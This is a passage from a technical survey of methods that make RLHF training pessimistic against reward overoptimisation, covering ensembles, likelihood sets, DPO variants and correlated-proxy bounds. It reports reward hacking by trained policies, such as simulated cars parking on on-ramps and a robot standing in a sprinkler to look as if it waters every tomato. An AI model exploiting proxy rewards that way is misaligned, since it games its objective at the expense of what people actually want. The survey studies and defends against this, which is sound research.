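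Rejection sampling avoids summing the minima over all possible texts, which would be infeasible. It draws a response $y$ from one of the policies, say $\pi_1$, accepts it with probability $\min_\ell\pi_\ell(y\mid x)/\pi_1(y\mid x)$, and otherwise tries again. The accepted responses follow $\pi_{\text{out}}$ exactly. Each try succeeds with probability equal to the sum of the minima, 60% in the example, so sampling slows down when the policies disagree.

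Barla and colleagues prove that, with high probability, PEPO's shortfall against any comparator in the KL-penalised objective is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_c)\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{N}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $C(\pi_c)$ is the comparator's coverage coefficient, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, $N$ the number of comparisons, and $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ the numbers of prompts and responses. As with other worst-case methods, the data need to cover only the comparator. The advance is that the method doesn't have to know the probabilities with which the responses in the data arose. But the proof covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, and because of the factor $|\mathcal A|^2$ the bound has no numerical force for text.

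The proof also shows how many policies are needed to ensure caution. Even if errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, five models will all overrate a response one time in 32, so the more responses there are, the more will be overrated by all five. Barla and colleagues bound the chance of a similar failure, for a given pair of responses, by $e^{-2L/7}$, where $L$ is the number of policies. To rule it out for all prompts and pairs with probability at least $1-\delta$, they need $L$ to be at least $3.5\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$. With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 responses and $\delta=0.05$, that is 84 policies. They used two to four for their language models, and with four the bound allows a 32% chance of failure for a given pair. More policies would mean less data for each. In a small test with 20 responses, learning was fastest with three policies.

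The practical results are nonetheless good. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion on UltraFeedback. Llama 3 70B judged the trained models' answers to 805 prompts against those of the starting model. DPO's win rate rose at first and then dropped sharply on all four models, while PEPO's stayed higher throughout. PEPO gained more on the 34B model and on Llama 3.1 8B than on the two weaker ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, rejection sampling gave a win rate of 72.7% after one pass through the data and 69.1% after three, so PEPO may reduce the decline rather than prevent it.

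PEPO also beat a chi-squared method by Huang and colleagues, which measures uncertainty by distance from the reference policy. In one test with three responses, the best response made up 93% of the data, but the reference policy almost never gave it. The chi-squared method treated that response as uncertain because it was rare under the reference policy, and chose a worse one. PEPO, which relies on agreement between policies trained on the data, chose the best response. The researchers expect the gap between the methods to narrow when the data come from the reference policy.

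The exact sampler was impractical for long training runs. As the policies diverged, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and generating and judging answers to the 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one A100 processor. For most of the large-scale tests, Barla and colleagues therefore took the minimum at each token, which took about 1.25 hours. This version is even more pessimistic, because a different policy can supply the minimum at each token. Its win rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 67.8% after one pass, about five points lower than with rejection sampling.

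### Use in practice

The studies described here provide no evidence that AI companies train their released models this way. The closest link is the study by Yan and colleagues. Four of its nine authors worked at Baichuan AI, a Chinese developer of language models, and they used some of the company's internal prompts, but they don't report using the method in a released model. Coste and colleagues, like Barla and colleagues, worked at universities and trained their models for research. These studies don't rule out use inside AI companies.

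Computing requirements are one plausible obstacle. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a different design for reward models, notes that ensembles often need more compute for training or inference. PEPO keeps memory use low by having its policies share a frozen model, to which each policy adds trainable parameters amounting to about 0.5% to 1.5% of the total. But its output is a sampling procedure, not a single set of weights, so a developer cannot continue training from it, and Barla and colleagues recommend PEPO only as the last step.

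## Sets made from the likelihood of the preference data

An ensemble represents the plausible rewards by a handful of examples, which may leave out the one that matters. A likelihood set instead contains every reward, within some class of models $\mathcal G$, that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best fit $\hat r$. If $y_i^+$ is the preferred response in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ the other, the average loss and the set are

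$$L(r)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),\qquad \mathcal R=\{r\in\mathcal G:\ N L(r)\le N L(\hat r)+\xi\},$$

where $\xi$ is the radius. If response A beats response B in 70 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting reward difference is 0.85, and with $\xi=2$ the set allows differences from 0.42 to 1.30. If A wins 7 of 10, the best fit is the same, but the range runs from −0.46 to 2.42, so B may be the better response. For two responses that no comparison connects, only the class $\mathcal G$ limits the difference.

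The set therefore widens automatically where data are scarce. Finding its worst member is hard because nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a dataset about equally well.

### An ellipsoid in the last layer

Near its maximum, the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic in the parameters, so a likelihood set is roughly an ellipsoid. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvPO, a method that uses an ellipsoid for only the last layer of the reward model. The conference version is titled *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*.

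The last layer multiplies a list of features $e(x,y)$ by weights $\hat\phi$ to produce the reward $\hat\phi^\top e(x,y)$. AdvPO keeps the features fixed and treats only the weights as uncertain. Zhang and colleagues argue that the features come largely from pretraining on huge amounts of text and therefore generalise well, while the weights depend entirely on the comparisons. They define

$$M=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{y\in\{y_i^+,\,y_i^-\}}e(x_i,y)\,e(x_i,y)^\top,\qquad \Phi=\Big\{\phi:\ \sqrt{(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M(\phi-\hat\phi)}\le b\Big\}.$$

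To fix the reward level, AdvPO measures the policy against a set of reference responses, such as the preferred responses in the data. Let $g$ be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of the reference responses. The policy's advantage under weights $\phi$ is $g^\top\phi$, and the method of Lagrange multipliers gives the worst weights in the ellipsoid and the advantage under them:

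$$\phi_w=\hat\phi-\frac{b\,M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}},\qquad \min_{\phi\in\Phi}g^\top\phi=g^\top\hat\phi-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}.$$

Zhu and colleagues derived this penalty for linear rewards, with the reference responses as the baseline. During training, the reward for each response is $\phi_w^\top e(x,y)$ instead of its proxy reward. As the policy changes, so do $g$ and, with it, the worst weights.

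AdvPO takes one minimum for the whole policy, which, as before, is never more pessimistic than taking a separate minimum for each response. If a policy gives two responses half the time each, with feature differences $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and $M$ is the identity matrix, the separate penalties average $b$ and the joint penalty is $0.71b$. Feature differences in exactly opposite directions cancel in the joint penalty.

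One step in the construction looks doubtful. Comparisons carry information only about feature differences, but $M$ adds up the features of each response separately. If a feature takes the same value in both responses of every comparison, the likelihood doesn't depend on its weight. The feature's values still increase $M$, so the ellipsoid is narrow in a direction where the true weight could be anything. A policy that changes this feature relative to the reference responses would then get too small a penalty. The proof also assumes an infinitely wide network, and in practice the researchers tuned $b^2$ over the values 1, 5, 10 and 15, so the set has no stated probability of containing the true weights.

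In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on two datasets, Anthropic HH (conversations that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). Their first test used a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, 30% random mislabelling and no KL penalty. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, raised the proxy reward on both datasets, but the gold reward eventually fell. AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the KL divergence small. The last-layer uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold rewards on both datasets, but the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with it on TL;DR.

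A second test used reward models trained on human verdicts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. AdvPO's results, in percent, were as follows:

| Opponent | HH: win / tie / lose | TL;DR: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
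| Same uncertainty, separate penalties | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

On TL;DR, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO and a version of itself without reference responses by the same margin, which suggests that the worst-case objective alone added little there. AdvPO led PPO with reference responses, which lacks only the worst-case objective, by 16 points on TL;DR and 10.5 on HH. These leads are 1.7 and 1.9 standard errors, based on 100 and 200 prompts respectively. The worst-case objective probably helps, but on TL;DR the choice of reference responses seems to matter more.

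### Charging the worst case for a poor fit

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, work with the likelihood directly. Instead of limiting the loss, they let an imaginary adversary choose any reward in the class and charge it for fitting the comparisons badly:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal G}\Big\{\eta\big[R(\pi,r)-R(\pi_{\text{base}},r)-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+L(r)\Big\}.$$

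Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy, and a larger $\eta$ makes the adversary accept a worse fit to lower the policy's advantage. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) relates this kind of penalty to a likelihood set. For a given policy, the adversary's choice $r_w$ is the worst of all rewards that fit at least as well, because a worse reward with an equal or better fit would have made the sum smaller. The penalty therefore selects the worst member of some likelihood set, though $\eta$ determines the set's radius only indirectly.

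A simple case shows how the adversary responds to the amount of data. Let one pair of responses make up a share $f$ of all comparisons, with A winning a fraction $p$ of them, and let no other comparison constrain their rewards. If the policy always gives A and the baseline always gives B, setting the derivative to zero yields a worst-case reward difference $\Delta$ with

$$\sigma(\Delta)=p-\frac{\eta}{f}.$$

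Liu and colleagues used $\eta=0.005$ in their experiments. With that value and $p=0.7$, A's chance of winning falls to 65% if the pair makes up a tenth of the data and to 20% if it makes up a hundredth. If the pair makes up less than about 0.7% of the data, only the reward class stops the difference from falling further.

### How a supervised term appears beside DPO

Solving this problem directly would mean training a policy and an adversarial reward model against each other. Liu and colleagues avoid that with the device behind direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. As noted earlier, any policy $\pi$ is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective for the reward $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Putting this reward into the loss $L$ cancels the constants and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

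$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sigma\Big(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\Big).$$

DPO minimises this loss by gradient descent, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It still depends on a learned reward, which is implicit in the policy, so it can still overoptimise.

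Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the first is preferred to the second. The DPO loss is zero for any policy that sometimes gives the first response and never gives the second, even if it gives the worthless third response half the time. The KL penalty built into DPO doesn't prevent this, because an infinite reward difference best fits a comparison that always goes one way.

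Their remedy follows from exchanging the maximum and the minimum. Once the adversary moves first, the policy's best reply to a reward $r$ is the exact solution $\pi_r$, and its penalised value is $\tau\,\mathbb E_x\log Z_r(x)$, with $Z_r(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r(x,y)/\tau}]$. For a baseline response $y_0$, the implied reward is

$$r(x,y_0)=\tau\log\frac{\pi_r(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}+\tau\log Z_r(x),$$

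so subtracting it from $\tau\log Z_r(x)$ leaves $-\tau\log\pi_r(y_0\mid x)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $r$. The whole problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\eta\tau\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big]+L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the loss of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the data as the baseline. In the example with three responses, the fine-tuning term drives the probability of the first response to 1. Others had already added such a term for practical reasons, and the derivation connects it to a worst case over rewards.

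Exchanging the maximum and minimum requires a condition on the reward class. For any two rewards in the class, there must be a third that is at least as good for the adversary, against every policy, as a weighted average of the two. Convex classes, such as linear rewards with bounded weights, meet this condition. Huang and colleagues object that language models don't satisfy the convexity conditions behind such guarantees, and that the method can fail without them.

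Their counterexample uses the earlier prompt with two rare responses and allows only two possible rewards. These rewards fit the data equally well when neither rare response appears in it. If the reference policy is the baseline, the supervised term can't separate the rewards either, because that policy gives the two rare responses equal probability. RPO may therefore return the same bad policy as DPO. If the class also contained the average of the two rewards, the supervised term would favour it, since $Z_r$ is smaller for the average. At $\tau=0.1$ and $n=100$, the resulting policy would give the rare responses about 2% of the time in total. Large networks can represent many intermediate rewards, so they may come closer to the condition than this class does, but the proof doesn't cover them.

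In the 2024 experiments with two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% and 54% of cases. With 150 examples each, the standard error is about four points. On the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. Liu and colleagues also report that the preferred responses kept a higher probability during training with RPO than with DPO, and they treat this as evidence of less overoptimisation. However, this is weak evidence about true quality, because RPO's supervised term directly rewards that probability.

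### Replacing the logarithm in DPO

Huang and colleagues avoid the convexity condition by adding the chi-squared penalty discussed earlier to the KL penalty, which they consider too weak by itself. Their algorithm, χPO, can use the chi-squared penalty without a separate reward model.

The DPO device requires the best policy to give every response some probability, and a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to zero. χPO therefore combines the two penalties into $\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\frac{\tau}{2}\chi^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the implied reward

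$$r(x,y)=\tau\,\varphi\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)+\text{a constant for each prompt},\qquad \varphi(z)=z+\log z.$$

The modified DPO loss replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$ and clips extreme reward differences. Any positive weight on the KL term gives the same guarantee, because the term is needed only to keep the probabilities above zero.

The extra $z$ slows the growth in probability of overrated responses. With rewards between 0 and $R$, a KL penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor on the order of $e^{R/\tau}$, while the combined penalty limits this factor to the order of $1+R/\tau$. For $R/\tau=10$, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. In the example with two rare responses, 100 comparisons and the wrong reward, the combined penalty at $\tau=0.1$ cuts the probability of the worthless response from 60% to 3%, and the loss relative to the safe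 response from 0.30 to 0.03.

With this protection, the χPO policy earns less than the KL-penalised policy when the learned reward is right (0.50 against 0.80). If the right and the wrong reward are equally likely, the two policies earn about the same on average (0.48 for χPO and 0.50 for the KL-penalised policy), so in this case χPO improves the worst outcome but not the average.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound on χPO's loss against a comparator $\pi_c$ that is proportional to $\sqrt{C(\pi_c)/n}$ if the developer sets $\tau$ to suit that comparator. A developer who doesn't know the coverage $C(\pi_c)$ can still choose a single $\tau$ that works for all comparators, but the bound then grows with $C(\pi_c)$ instead of its square root. They leave open how to find the best $\tau$ from data.

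### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

Xu and colleagues see a KL penalty as too weak for some policies and too strict for others. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), changes the reward model and then trains the policy to maximise the new reward without a KL penalty.

PET makes the adversarial game manageable by restricting the policy to best-of-$n$ sampling. No policy training is needed, because selecting with $r$ itself gives the highest score under $r$ of any way of choosing among the same $n$ responses. Starting from an ordinary reward model, each step of PET works as follows:

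1. Draw $n$ responses per prompt and select the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Draw another response from the reference policy.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers the reward of the selected response relative to the reference response, while also reducing the loss on a batch of comparisons.

The step treats the selected responses as fixed. It still follows the gradient of the full objective, because a small change in the selection has no first-order effect on the score at the optimum. The step lowers rewards that the comparisons don't support. Xu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model fitted the comparisons as well as the original did, so the data allowed considerable pessimism.

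They tested PET in 2025 with policies and reward models of 1 billion parameters. On TL;DR, a 32-billion-parameter model judged the summaries against human-written ones, and the starting model won 25.6% of the time. Training with PPO gave these results:

| Reward | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
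| PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Dropping the KL penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward but raised the win rate of the one trained with PET. A policy with a large KL divergence can therefore still be good. PET's win rate was only slightly higher than that of the usual recipe, an ordinary reward with a KL penalty, but in direct comparisons PET's summaries won 57.2% of the time.

The theory doesn't explain this success, because it compares PET only with best-of-$n$ policies. Best-of-64 sampling, which PET used here, has a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the policy it samples. PPO reached a divergence of 114, so its responses were far outside the range on which PET had corrected the reward model.

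With best-of-$n$ selection instead of PPO, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% at $n=64$. The ordinary reward model's win rate was higher still at $n=128$, so overoptimisation had not visibly set in at $n=64$. PET must therefore also have improved the ranking of responses in some way besides reducing overoptimisation.

The second task was to continue film reviews from the IMDB website in a positive tone. The model that scored the reviews had also produced the training labels, so the score is the true reward. PET's policy trained without a KL penalty here too, but Xu and colleagues did not report the fourfold comparison for this task. Averaged over two runs, their results for the main methods were:

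| Method | TL;DR win rate | IMDB positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a KL penalty | 40.5 ± 0.3 | 92.0 ± 0.2 |
| DPO | 37.5 ± 1.3 | 95.0 ± 0.0 |
| RPO | 33.6 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.4 |
| χPO | 38.2 ± 1.0 | 93.0 ± 0.2 |
| PPO on the PET reward, no KL penalty | 41.4 ± 0.6 | 96.1 ± 2.2 |

PET had the highest average on both tasks, but its lead over DPO on IMDB is smaller than the spread between its own two runs. RPO did worse than DPO on both tasks, and χPO did slightly better than DPO on one and worse on the other. The models were small, and the developers of a competing method ran the tests, using their own implementation of χPO. Still, RPO and χPO did not consistently outperform DPO, despite their stronger guarantees.

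### Penalties computed response by response

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, return to a box in which each response has its own margin of error $\kappa(x,y)$. The worst reward is $\hat r-\kappa$, and the exact solution for it is the DPO policy with adjusted probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{robust}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\tau}.$$

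A developer can therefore apply the method to a trained DPO model without training it again.

The margins come from a graph for each prompt. The graph links two responses if the data compare them, and the weight of the link is the number of comparisons. Ahmed and colleagues use this graph to derive an ellipsoid that contains the true rewards with high probability, and take its extent for each response as the margin. If the data compare A with B 100 times and B with C once, the margins for A, B and C are in the proportion 0.34 : 0.34 : 0.67. C gets the largest penalty, but only 0.33 more than B, although the reward difference between them is uncertain by 1.0 on the same scale. The penalties differ by less than this uncertainty because the box lets all three rewards fall at once, while the ellipsoid fixes their average at zero. Penalising differences from a baseline would avoid this loss of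 caution.

The evidence comes mainly from a gridworld, a simple simulated map with safe and risky actions. When the researchers doubled the randomness of the environment, the robust policy earned 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and violated constraints 73% less often. They scored a language model with 0.5 billion parameters differently, by how clearly it separated preferred from rejected responses. Its preference accuracy stayed at 58%, so this test gives no evidence of better answers.

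Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a penalty for best-of-$n$ selection that doesn't use the comparisons at all. They train a small network to reproduce the internal features that the reward model computes for typical responses. The network's error tends to be large on unusual responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. Yu and colleagues trained the network on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and then tested three sets of problems, with these accuracies in percent at $n=512$:

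| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the harm from a large $n$. But ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response was almost as good on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. The benefit therefore came largely from avoiding unusual responses, including ones without the required answer format, and less from a better estimate of the true reward. The relative contributions could be different with a more reliable reward model.

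### Where the data must come from

The methods make different demands on the data:

| Method | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| AdvPO | Features of the compared responses, and reference responses of reasonable quality |
| RPO | Comparisons that cover the comparator and the baseline |
| χPO | Comparisons between responses from the reference policy |
| PET | Comparisons that cover a good best-of-$n$ policy |
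| Robust DPO | For each prompt, comparisons that connect all the responses |
| Caution penalty | Prompts and typical responses, for which the reward model is reliable |

χPO's requirement is easy to violate, and the earlier comparison with PEPO showed how a chi-squared penalty can then treat a well-tested response as uncertain. RPO and PET, like PEPO, don't need to know who wrote the responses. In RPO and PET, a lack of data shows up in the loss, where changing an untested reward costs the adversary nothing.

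Preference datasets for open-ended text often compare only two responses to a prompt. This leaves almost every response that a model could write without a comparison linking it to another, so the theorem behind robust DPO's margins doesn't apply. All the methods except the caution penalty also rely on the Bradley–Terry model.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025), addresses a separate problem, a change in the prompts. Its ambiguity set contains prompt distributions near the training distribution, not rewards. That protects a model whose users ask for more reasoning, say, than the training prompts did. It doesn't protect against a reward model that overrates long answers to every prompt, because no change in the mix of prompts corrects that error. Conversely, a policy that is robust to wrong rewards on average over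 the training prompts may do badly on a kind of prompt that was rare among them. Liu and colleagues prove that their guarantee carries over to new prompts, but the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a prompt's new frequency to its old one. If one kind of prompt becomes ten times as common, the bound on the loss can be ten times as large.

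## Sets of all rewards that correlate with the proxy

Ensembles and likelihood sets are built from preference data, so they cannot be used when someone wrote the proxy by hand or when the comparisons behind a reward model are unavailable. Another kind of set needs only one number, a correlation $r$. It contains every reward whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ on the reference policy's behaviour, and it allows any error on behaviour that the reference policy never produces.

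### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, introduced this assumption to define reward hacking, a common name for exploiting errors in a reward. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in the behaviour they have in mind. In one example, a few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two correlate in ordinary driving. But a policy trained only to raise average speed parks its cars on the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps never reach their destinations.

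In this section $r$ is a correlation, and capital letters stand for rewards. Let $P$ be the proxy reward and $T$ the true reward, both shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy's occupancy measure. The assumption is then

$$\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[P\,T]=r>0,$$

and a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy hacks the reward if $\mathbb E_\pi[T]<0$, which means that it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Requiring a positive correlation rules out rewards that nobody would have used as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The definition is narrower than overoptimisation, since a policy can pass its peak and still do better than the reference policy.

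The correlation may be modest. With $r=0.4$, a linear prediction from the proxy explains only 16% of the variance in the true reward, even on the reference policy's behaviour.

### From a correlation to a lower bound

The difference $P-rT$ has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind the earlier chi-squared bound therefore limits its average under any other policy to $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Rearranging gives the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues:

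$$\mathbb E_\pi[T]\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[P]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the part in brackets. In the proxy's original units, it subtracts $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the expected proxy reward, with $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The penalty is zero when the proxy correlates perfectly with the true reward. The reference policy scores zero, so any policy with a positive score earns more true reward than the reference policy.

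There may be no policy with a positive lower bound, even when the proxy ranks the responses correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with a small example, which we can read as a case with two prompts. For one prompt, the policy chooses between a good and a bad response, and the proxy ranks them correctly. For the other, only one response is available, and its proxy reward is low. With $r=0.4$, always giving the good response raises the true reward by 0.69 standard deviations, but the lower bound for this policy is −0.89, and no policy has a positive bound. This is because, although the correlation within the first prompt is perfect, 84% of the proxy's variance lies between the prompts, where the policy has no influence.

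The value of $r$ depends on the reward level of each prompt, which is undetermined when the reward model is trained on comparisons. Standardising the rewards within each prompt would avoid this problem.

For a language model that writes a single response, a penalty on the occupancy measure is the same as a penalty on response probabilities. In longer tasks the two differ, because small changes in each action can add up to a large change in what happens. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulation of insulin dosing, where a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at any moment takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a bound like theirs. They expect the difference to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

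### Estimating the density ratio

Computing $\chi^2$ requires the density ratio

$$L(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)},$$

which says how much more often the new policy visits a state-action pair than the reference policy does. For a single response from a language model, both probabilities can be computed directly. In a traffic simulator they cannot, so ORPO estimates the ratio with a discriminator, a network trained to tell samples of the two policies' behaviour apart. The network $f$ minimises

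$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[\log(1+e^{-f})\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[\log(1+e^{f})\big],$$

and the best possible $f$ equals $\log L$. If a pair appears 30 times in a sample from the new policy and 10 times in an equally large sample from the reference policy, the network should give odds of three to one that the pair came from the new policy, and those odds are the ratio.

Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. After each discriminator update, ORPO subtracts $\lambda L/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward of every pair, then improves the policy with PPO.

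The estimate is least reliable for pairs with large ratios, which can add the most to $\chi^2$. Suppose the new policy spends 1% of its time on a pair with a ratio of 10,000. This pair adds 100 to $\chi^2$, but the reference policy visits it only once in a million steps, so a sample from the reference policy may not contain it.

### How ORPO performed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO in five environments. Besides traffic and insulin dosing, where the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin over the patient's health, they used a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. A fourth task trained a language model on a small reward model, with a larger one as the gold reward. In the last, a robot waters tomatoes in a gridworld and earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where every tomato appears watered. The median true (or gold) rewards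 over five random seeds were:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions |
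| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the policy did worse than the reference policy in all five tasks. Penalising the occupancy measure instead of the actions made the largest difference in the glucose and tomato tasks. For the language model, chi-squared scored 0.13 higher than KL, which is less than the variation between seeds under KL (0.27). The table shows each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer would not have.

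### The worst case over the whole set

ORPO maximises a lower bound. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead solve the worst-case problem exactly for the set

$$\mathcal R_r=\big\{R:\ \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R]=0,\ \ \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R^2]=1,\ \ \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R\,P]=r\big\}.$$

Fixing the reward's mean and variance loses no generality, because shifting or rescaling a reward doesn't change which policies are better. The set is coupled across states, because each condition is an average over all of them.

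The conditions concern the reference policy, but the objective is an average under the new one. A change of measure puts both on the same footing: the average of $R$ under the new policy equals the average of $L\cdot R$ under the reference policy. Liu and colleagues then find the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers. Splitting both factors into parts gives the same answer more quickly. Write $g=\mathbb E_\pi[P]$ for the policy's proxy gain in standard deviations, and let

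$$R=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W,\qquad L=1+gP+U.$$

Here $W$ and $U$ have mean zero and are uncorrelated with $P$ under the reference policy. $W$ has variance 1 and $U$ has variance $\chi^2-g^2$. Multiplying out leaves

$$\mathbb E_\pi[R]=rg+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[U\,W].$$

Only $W$ is free, and the average is lowest when $W$ points exactly opposite to $U$. The worst-case reward is therefore

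$$R_w=rP-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L-1-gP}{\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}},$$

and the policy maximises

$$r\,\mathbb E_\pi[P]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[P]^2}.$$

The worst-case reward is lowest for behaviour that has become more common than a linear relation to its proxy reward would explain. Like the chi-squared bound, the formula applies only if the reference policy sometimes visits every state-action pair that the new policy visits. The rewards in the set lie on the surface of a sphere, so the set isn't convex. This doesn't change the minimum, because a linear function over the solid ball also reaches its minimum on the surface. For a policy with a positive proxy gain, a higher correlation can only raise the worst-case value, so $r$ can be treated as a lower limit on the correlation.

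The new term, $-\mathbb E_\pi[P]^2$, makes the bound tighter. The ORPO bound allows the error to point in any direction, including along the proxy itself, where the known correlation already fixes it. With $r=0.4$ and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the two bounds on the true improvement are as follows:

| $\chi^2$ | ORPO bound | Max-min bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
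| 1.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.74 | −0.52 |
| 4 | −2.08 | −1.19 |

A gain of one standard deviation requires $\chi^2$ to be at least 1, and the guarantee is positive only when $\chi^2$ is below about 1.19, which leaves a narrow range. Both bounds cross zero at the same point because, for any policy with a positive proxy gain, each bound is positive exactly when $\chi^2<g^2/(1-r^2)$. The two methods therefore certify the same policies as better than the reference policy, but they differ in how much improvement they guarantee and in which policy they pick.

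A policy reaches the minimum of $\chi^2=1$ only if it multiplies each probability by exactly $1+P$, which ordinary training does not do. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, a KL-penalised policy that gains one standard deviation has $\chi^2=1.72$, and its guarantee is positive only if the correlation $r$ exceeds 0.65. Best-of-64 sampling gains 2.3 standard deviations at $\chi^2\approx31$ and would need a correlation of 0.91 for a positive guarantee.

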